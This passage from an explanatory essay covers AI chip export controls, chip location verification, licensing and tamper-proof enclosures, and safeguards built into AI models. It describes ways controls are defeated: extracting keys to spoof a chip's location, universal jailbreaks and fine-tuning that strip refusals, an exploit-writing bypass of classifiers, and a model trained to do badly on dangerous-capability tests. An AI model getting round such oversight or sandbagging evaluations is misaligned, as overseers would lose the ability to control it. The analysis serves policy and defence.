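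In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China. It reversed the decision in July and then announced it would take 15 percent of the revenue, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China warned its companies not to buy American chips.

The limit rose again in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. Officials now consider each application for China on its merits. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. Shipments of any model to China may not exceed half the number sold to American users. An independent American laboratory must also check each shipment's performance, though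 it may test a sample.

Few chips had reached China by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Beijing's warning to Chinese companies may partly explain why so few chips had arrived.

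A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing time in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equal to about 758 H100s. It applies to the total in one data centre or several linked ones, so dividing the work among weaker chips doesn't avoid it. The limits on supercomputers had no such rule for clusters.

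Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

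### Nvidia's limit on mining

Early in 2021 gamers could hardly find a new graphics card at its normal price, partly because people were buying cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners run huge numbers of calculations to try to find one whose result earns a reward. In February Nvidia announced that it would limit its new card, the RTX 3060, to mining Ethereum at about half the speed it was capable of. The company wanted miners to buy a separate line of products without video outputs.

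Nvidia said that the card's driver looked for certain characteristics of Ethereum mining, but did not publish the details. One obvious characteristic is how mining uses memory. Each attempt reads about 8 kilobytes from scattered places in a data set of several gigabytes, so the speed of the card's memory determines the speed of mining. The RTX 3060 reads 360 gigabytes a second, enough for about 44 million attempts. A mining program makes these scattered reads at the memory's full speed for hours, which is quite unlike what a game does.

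A limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove, but Nvidia said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware also checked each other through a secure exchange. In March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia published a test driver that contained code from internal development and removed the limit in many set-ups. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

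| Date | What happened | Mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | about 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia publishes the test driver by mistake | up to 100% on the RTX 3060 |
| From May 2021 | Nvidia sells a revised RTX 3060 and limited versions of other cards, which do not work with that driver | about 50% |
| August 2021 | a mining program gets around part of the limit | about 70% |
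| May 2022 | mining programs remove the limit on nearly all the cards | about 100% |
| September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | none |

The limit on the revised cards therefore held completely for about three months and partly for another eight. A miner who bought one in late May 2021 and always used the best program available would have lost about a quarter of the card's possible output by the time Ethereum mining ended. The limit made the cards less appealing to miners, but mining at half speed could still be profitable while the price of the currency was high. Cards stayed scarce through 2021, and their prices fell in 2022 along with cryptocurrency prices. It is hard for anyone outside Nvidia to tell how many cards the limit saved for gamers.

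The limit also attracted criminals. In February 2022 somebody distributed a program that supposedly removed the limit but contained malicious software. The same month a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limit. The group leaked two of Nvidia's software-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's.

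### Missing circuits and disabled ones

If only software disables a feature, an owner can restore it by defeating the software, but no program can add a circuit that a chip lacks. The export version of Netscape's browser contained strong encryption because the US government let it use long keys with approved banks. By 1998, a free Australian program called Fortify could enable that encryption for every website.

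In December 2010 AMD released the Radeon HD 6950, a cheaper version of its best graphics card with some of the processing units switched off. Within about two weeks owners found that they could switch the units back on by installing the more expensive card's firmware. AMD reportedly disabled the units permanently in later batches.

A manufacturer can disable part of a chip by burning fuses in it, like those that stop a console from running old software. The circuits are still there, but changing the firmware can't reconnect them. Intel's 486SX processor of 1991 was at first a full 486 with its floating-point arithmetic unit disabled. Customers who later wanted that unit had to buy a chip that was really a complete second processor and shut down the original.

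| Product | The missing capability | How long the limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon HD 6950 | switched off by firmware | about two weeks |
| First RTX 3060 | held back by driver and firmware | less than three weeks |
| Revised mining-limited cards | held back by driver and firmware | three months in full, eleven in part |
| A800 | built into the A100, cut at the factory | no known restoration in four years |
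| H20 | sold with most of the H100's calculating speed removed | no known restoration in nearly three years |

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Millions of gamers and miners could experiment on their own cards, whereas few people outside large companies own an A800, and those companies could use better software to work around its slow connection. But the comparison is consistent with the history of consoles, where the flaws that makers could not repair were in the hardware and most of the others were in software.

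A limit that nobody can undo may still fail. The A800's connection stayed slow, but American officials abandoned the rule behind it after a year because the chip was still too useful. A permanent cut also affects every use of a product. Games need fast memory as much as mining does, so a card with slower memory would have been worse for both. To slow only mining, Nvidia had to leave the card capable of full speed and use software to restrict it, and miners could attack that software.

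## Controls proposed for AI chips

American limits on AI chips apply when a company sells or exports the chips. After that, neither the maker nor the government can normally tell where a chip is or what its owner is computing. Several proposed controls would keep working after the sale. The simplest would check roughly where a chip is. The most ambitious would seal it in an enclosure with a second processor that could stop the chip.

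### Chips in the wrong country

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives reasons to doubt the 2025 claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months, and Singapore had charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips smuggled to DeepSeek. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, sends them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

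In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Trackers in Nvidia's products would not have detected this, because TSMC was making chips that Huawei had designed.

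On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, where computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections and that Nvidia stopped selling to it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating.

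### Timing a reply

A satellite receiver in each chip would not help much. GPS signals are unreliable inside data centres, and researchers have falsified them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring how quickly a chip can answer a message:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
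3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. It multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 km per millisecond.

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 km and can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Any time the chip spent computing the signature reduces the maximum distance further. Radio signals travel faster than light in glass, but even at 300 km per millisecond the limit would be 1,500 km.

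A slow reply proves little about a chip's location, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS gives average round-trip times of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An owner can also delay replies on purpose. A regulator who only wants to know that a chip is outside China can treat every slow reply as a failed check, but many chips that really are outside China would then fail. IAPS thinks these chips could fail more than half the time under the strictest version of the test, which allows for signals travelling at the full speed of light.

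Locating chips is also harder near borders. A reply within 1 millisecond shows only that a chip is within 100 km of the server, and Kaliningrad in Russia is about that far from Gdansk in Poland. Regulators would need more servers near such places. Combining measurements from several servers gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km), according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

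The calculation also assumes that the key is still inside the chip. Smugglers who extracted the key could take the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and leave an ordinary PC in Singapore that uses the key to respond in the chip's place.

- If they don't have the key, the PC must forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Light in fibre needs 13 milliseconds each way, so the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds and fails the 10-millisecond test.
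- If they have extracted the key, the PC can sign the number itself and reply in 1 millisecond. The server then concludes that the chip is within 100 km of Singapore.

The check therefore locates whatever holds the key. The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments showed that people with physical access can extract signing keys from server processors. Smugglers would have to repeat such an attack on every chip, unless they found a flaw that gave them many keys at once. They could also keep the chip offline. A regulator would then know which buyer to investigate, but not where the chip had gone.

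Location verification is cheap compared with what it protects. IAPS first estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would need only a firmware update, since the chips already contain the necessary hardware.

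Nvidia already offers a location check in Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors chips in data centres. It introduced the software as an optional service, but on 30 November 2026 it said it would require it at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software was then monitoring more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). To locate chips, it uses communication delays and other data from the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

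Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which models the requirement covers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) also points out that a location check can't show who is using a chip, so it would not reveal a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The first version would have given companies 180 days to add location verification to advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted or tampered with.

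In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. This would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the law takes effect.

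The department could choose timed messages or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Unlike timed messages, audits work in data centres with no internet connection.

The bill also addresses kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which disables it outside a permitted area. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill must not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". As quoted, this clause does not forbid such mechanisms, although the Center, which supports the bill, says it does. A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and a later law could require one.

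On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach this bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The text legislators put forward, which is not yet law, includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), published on 9 December.

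### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would let a regulator act on the chip itself, whereas a location check only provides information. The chip would work normally only while it had a recent signed licence. To get one, the owner sends the licence issuer a random number generated by the chip. The issuer signs the number together with an allowance, such as three months of computing. The chip checks the signature and reduces the allowance as it works. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

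*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes two ways to make a chip depend on a licence. In one, from the research organisation RAND, a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expires. In the other, James Petrie, a researcher on chip security, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and controls a piece of essential circuitry, so disabling one achieves little. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

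The regulator has to trust that nobody can steal the issuer's signing key or make the blocks skip their check. In Petrie's design the matching public keys are part of the circuit and nobody can replace them in chips already sold, so a thief with the signing key could license smuggled chips indefinitely. Sony had a similar problem after outsiders calculated the PlayStation 3's keys. The chip's owner has to trust the issuer to keep renewing the licence.

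### Counting the computation

Some rules depend on how much computing was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but relies on them to report the figure. A meter in each chip could check that figure.

An H100 can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single chip would need about 117,000 days to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips would get there in about 29 days, even if they spent so much time waiting that they ran at 40 percent of full speed. Each would have counted only 10^21 operations, so the meter on one chip cannot show that a developer has passed the limit. The system must also establish which chips worked on the same model and add up their counts without including anything twice.

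The H100 already has counters for its operations. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest protection, because engineers designed them to find faults and the firmware can access them. Even an accurate count would miss some ways of making a capable model, such as training a small model on the answers of a larger one or improving an existing model with a training run below the limit.

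### Limits on linking chips

Another proposal would hinder the training of large models by letting a chip exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips. One version would limit all other connections to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

In the earlier example, a chip calculates for ten seconds and then exchanges 1,200 gigabytes. The exchange takes two seconds at 600 GB/s but 20 minutes at 1 GB/s, which makes each round about a hundred times as long. But the developer could use a training method that exchanges results only once every 500 rounds. Those 500 rounds would then take 6,200 seconds (5,000 of calculation and 1,200 of communication), compared with 6,000 seconds using the fast connection and an exchange after every round.

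Exchanging results less often can make a model learn less from each round, so the real penalty would be larger. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A regulator who relies on this limit has to assume that such methods won't work for the largest models. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would stop the training of those models without stopping legitimate scientific computing.

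### A sealed box with its own processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could do all of these jobs. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt, record or block it.

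For example, the guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. A rival government could check the statement without seeing the model. The processors could also enforce rules, such as one that stops a training run if the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a test is hard to make reliable, because a developer could train the model to do badly on it.

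If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the secret keys. It could also burn out fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently. The tamper detector is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. The guarantee processor might block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware about every three months. Different versions would let different people set the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of governments voting together.

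Putting the memory inside the enclosure defends against the interposer attacks of 2025, but it makes security depend entirely on the enclosure. A very sensitive detector would sometimes react to vibration or a repair. If the fuses were in use and one enclosure in a thousand reacted this way each year, a data centre with 100,000 of them would lose 100 expensive chips annually. A less sensitive detector would be easier for an attacker to evade.

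Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has measured how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down.

### Which of these could work now

Ansari rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term (it needs engineering but no new research), requiring research and development, or speculative.

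| Proposal | What the controller has to trust | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by timing | the chip's key is still secret, and nobody has taken over the servers | near-term in software; needs research for strong tamper resistance |
| Expiring licence | the issuer's key is secret, and the chip can't skip the check | needs research |
| Metering | owners can't alter the counts, and no chips are missing from the total | needs research |
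| Limits on linking chips | training needs fast connections | speculative in the chip; near-term for limits on cluster size |
| flexHEG | the enclosure detects every intrusion, and the firmware is sound | needs research |

Most of the mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable today work outside the chip. They include export controls, inspections, and cloud companies' billing records and power to cut off customers. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

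The proposal to require several governments to approve each large training run is speculative. Ansari compares it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, and notes that no one has built a prototype or worked out what happens if one government doesn't reply.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. A company that started now would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest. Ansari's main worry is that these slow mechanisms are the ones an international treaty would need most.

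### The argument over location checks

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say the government has very little information about where smuggled chips are. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, makes this complaint in its title. The Commerce Department's export bureau has few investigators, and a list of chips that have stopped responding would give them a place to start. IAPS admits that skilled opponents could defeat the check, but argues that it would still catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the rest.

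Location checks might also replace cruder restrictions, such as November's licence requirement for sales to whole countries. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia, told Martin that honest customers now face another layer of compliance, and that he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Some supporters also have a commercial interest, since three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location technology, according to Sputnik.

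In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relies on Foster's memory of these conversations, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia has decided to require its own tracking tool, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for its newer chips.

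Nvidia's security objection is more serious. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that a kill switch or backdoor in a chip would be a permanent flaw that criminals and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip.

This argument is good against remote control but weak against timing a reply. Signing a random number gives nobody power over the chip, although the software that reports the result could have flaws. Expiring licences do pose a real danger, because an attacker who shut down the licensing service for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and banks. A government that controlled the service could threaten to do the same, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable.

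### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, about two weeks after the US government had agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking features in chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and China published no evidence of any.

Transformer points out that neither the location check nor the Chip Security Act requires a backdoor. But the proposal still made an existing Nvidia product look suspicious, and Nvidia had no easy way to prove that the product had no backdoor. A buyer can test whether a chip does what its maker promises, but can hardly test for everything else its tens of billions of transistors might do.

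The episode is weaker evidence about buyers in general. China also wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, so the regulator had a reason to raise doubts whether or not it believed them. Customers in Malaysia or the Gulf may mind a location check less, especially if the alternative is waiting for a licence. Critics of the bill still fear that tracking will push some of these customers towards Huawei, though its chips were well behind Nvidia's in 2025.

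Petrie and colleagues propose to address this distrust by making the flexHEG's design fully open source, so that every government can examine it. They also want the supply chain monitored, so that each government can be confident that the factory built what the design shows.

### Compared with consoles and disc players

AI chips are much easier to keep track of than DVDs, which required the companies behind them to supervise hundreds of manufacturers and millions of anonymous customers. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, and a handful of companies design nearly all of those used for AI. Bulk buyers are companies with known addresses, and their data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance.

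Inspections make the biggest difference to how strong a lock must be. Nobody visits homes to check whether people have opened their consoles, so a console's lock has to withstand an owner who can work on it undisturbed. If inspectors can visit a data centre, a lock on its chips may only need to show evidence of tampering. Ansari recommends this standard, which the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that resist even governments. Evidence of tampering does little against smuggling, because inspectors can examine only the chips that are still there.

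The attacker may be a state with its own chip laboratories. Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than about $600. An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so an attacker can afford to spend much more on each one. If a laboratory spends $20 million on a method of extracting keys and then $1,000 per chip, attacking 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each adds $30 million to a $300 million purchase. A government that can't get the chips legally might be willing to pay the extra 10%.

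Console hackers usually publish their successes, which tells the manufacturer what went wrong. A state that broke the controls on an AI chip would have good reason to keep its method secret, so the regulator might keep trusting false replies for years.

IAPS compares a chip that works only in permitted countries to printers that accept only cartridges sold in their own region, and location checks to the lists that keep stolen phones off mobile networks. It also compares an imperfect check to a spam filter, which people find useful even though it misses the cleverest messages. That comparison fits small smugglers better than governments, because a spam filter that misses one message in a hundred does little harm, but one missed shipment could contain 10,000 chips. Ansari compares RAND's licences to Intel On Demand, a service that lets customers pay to activate features already in their processors.

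Attackers also benefit from the chips that companies have already sold. NVIDIA offers the signed reports in Fleet Intelligence on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. No update can add a guarantee processor or a tamper-proof enclosure to any chip already sold, and these chips will remain useful for training models for years.

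## Restrictions built into AI models

Most proposed chip controls would limit where people can use the chips or how much computing they can do. Such controls would have little effect on what a finished AI model helps users do, so developers also restrict the models themselves.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn a request into an answer. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. A developer who doesn't want the model to help people make biological weapons can intervene at four points:

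- in the training data, by leaving out texts on the subject so that the model never learns it;
- in later training, by showing the model examples of refusals, so that it usually declines to help although the knowledge is still in its parameters;
- while the model is running, with separate classifiers that check requests and answers and block some of them;
- before anyone uses the model, by giving access only to approved people.

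### Who has the machine

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so customers can only send it text and read what comes back. The developer can see their requests, change its classifiers for everybody at once, and close the account of someone who keeps probing the classifiers.

People can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The user then has the whole model, including any restrictions built into it, just as the owner of a music player has the decryption key stored inside it. Copy-protected files start out encrypted, but developers normally release open-weight models unencrypted so that people can adapt them.

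| Restriction | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Material left out of training | stays out unless the user supplies it | stays out unless the user supplies it or trains the model on it |
| Trained refusals | users may talk their way past them | users can remove them |
| Separate classifiers | the company runs them | users can leave them out |
| Approved users only | the company can check and withdraw access | ends when somebody publishes the parameters |

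Further training can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, and some open-weight models refuse few requests to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive cybersecurity and in biology that could serve good or bad ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

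A jailbreak for a hosted model is often only text, so it can spread as easily as DeCSS, which broke the copy protection on DVDs. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of forbidden answers. But the company can change the classifier on its own servers, whereas the film studios could not change the discs they had already sold.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published measurements of several generations of classifiers. Its staff write a "constitution", a list of rules for what to allow and block, and use it to produce training examples for the classifiers.

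*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guarded a model against dangerous questions about chemistry. In automated tests, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4 percent of the time against one with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In a public challenge that February, four people got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

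The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), needed less computing because it worked in two stages. In the first, a linear probe monitors every exchange by applying a simple formula to numbers the model has already calculated while answering. The probe therefore uses information from inside the model, which the fast filters in the impossibility theorems lack. The second stage is a larger classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system needed less extra computing than any other in the comparison and refused 0.05 percent of real requests, or one in 2,000. Testers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

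Those classifiers covered narrow subjects. Wrong refusals become much more common when a forbidden subject overlaps with many people's ordinary work, as it did for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so its classifiers had to cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. They also look for distillation, the training of a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detects one of these subjects, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

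People trying to win a reward spent more than 1,000 hours testing the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Another group combined harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

The classifiers switched to a weaker model in just under 5 percent of sessions. Malicious users are probably rare, so nearly all of those sessions were presumably harmless. Switching is less annoying than a refusal, but it still gives customers a worse product than they chose.

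### A deliberate margin of error

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin.

To see how the margin helps, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, every harmful request scores at least 80, and somebody finds a wording that lowers any score by 20.

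- If the classifier blocks scores of 75 and above, the wording gets harmful requests through, because one that scored 80 now scores 60.
- If it blocks scores of 50 and above, the same request still fails. The wording frees only requests that scored between 50 and 69, all of them harmless.

The second setting also blocks every harmless request between 50 and 79 from people who don't know the trick.

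Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic thought the researchers had reached only the safety margin.

The American government took the report more seriously. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched off Fable and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos, for all customers. The government lifted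 the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Hosting makes a restriction enforceable, but it also lets the company or a government take the product away from people who have done nothing wrong. No government could have withdrawn a console or an open-weight model from everyone in one evening.

Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of flagging more harmless programming requests. Later changes went in the other direction:

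| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | a weaker model steps in during just under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | stricter cybersecurity classifier | more wrong blocks in routine coding |
| 7 August | narrower biology classifier | about 85% fewer switches on biology |
| September | Fable 5.1 | about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for programmers |
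| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

At launch, Fable sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this allowed it to release Fable weeks or months earlier than if it had perfected the classifier first. Harmful and useful biology can look the same. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. The August update let through many more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

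The improvement came partly from greater accuracy and partly from a rule change in September, when Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks then fell by another 60 percent with Fable 5.2. If both reductions applied to the same users, 100 blocks in the summer would have become 40 and then 16. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones.

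Customers also gave up some privacy. From June the company kept all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. By September it was offering eligible businesses an exemption, and it planned a system to store the data on the customer's own cloud servers.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, but an organisation has to apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Life scientists get safeguards suited to laboratory research, and the other restrictions stay in place.

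Intel did something similar when it sold the 486SX with its floating-point unit disabled, but it did so to charge more for the full chip. Fable and Mythos cost the same. To use Mythos, an organisation has to provide evidence of who it is and what it does, so this is a licence in the older sense of conditional permission.

The licence covers a capability across several models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can use the same programme to get advanced cybersecurity functions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The difference between models can be modest. On a test with 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 percent. If only Mythos needed a licence, an attacker could use Opus instead with little loss of capability.

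Such a licence should be easier to enforce than the one for DVD keys, because Anthropic can end a customer's access at any time. The DVD licensing body could sue a manufacturer, but it couldn't take back a leaked key. Anthropic's licence is still vulnerable to a stolen login or a dishonest employee at an approved organisation. Anyone who stole the parameters could run and modify Mythos as they would an open-weight model.

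Someone must also decide who qualifies for the licence. The American government took part in deciding who could use Mythos, and in September only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5.1. A hospital in Kenya may need to find flaws in its software as urgently as one in Ohio. Anthropic has partly addressed this with Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a business customer's code and track repairs. Customers can use it without joining the verification programme, but it does not give them unrestricted use of the model.

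### Knowledge that the model never had

Data filtering is the only technical restriction that still works fairly well after a model has been downloaded. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in what the team removed from their training data.

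The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical word list, which left about 92 percent of documents untouched. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore those it classed as harmless. In the final part of training, the word list alone removed 9.36 percent of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96 percent, so the classifier classed nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

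O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless biology related to weapons-making, rather than on weapons-making itself, assuming that a model that lacked one kind of knowledge would lack the other. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone, and added a version that did not show the options side by side.

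On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge. The team then tried to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

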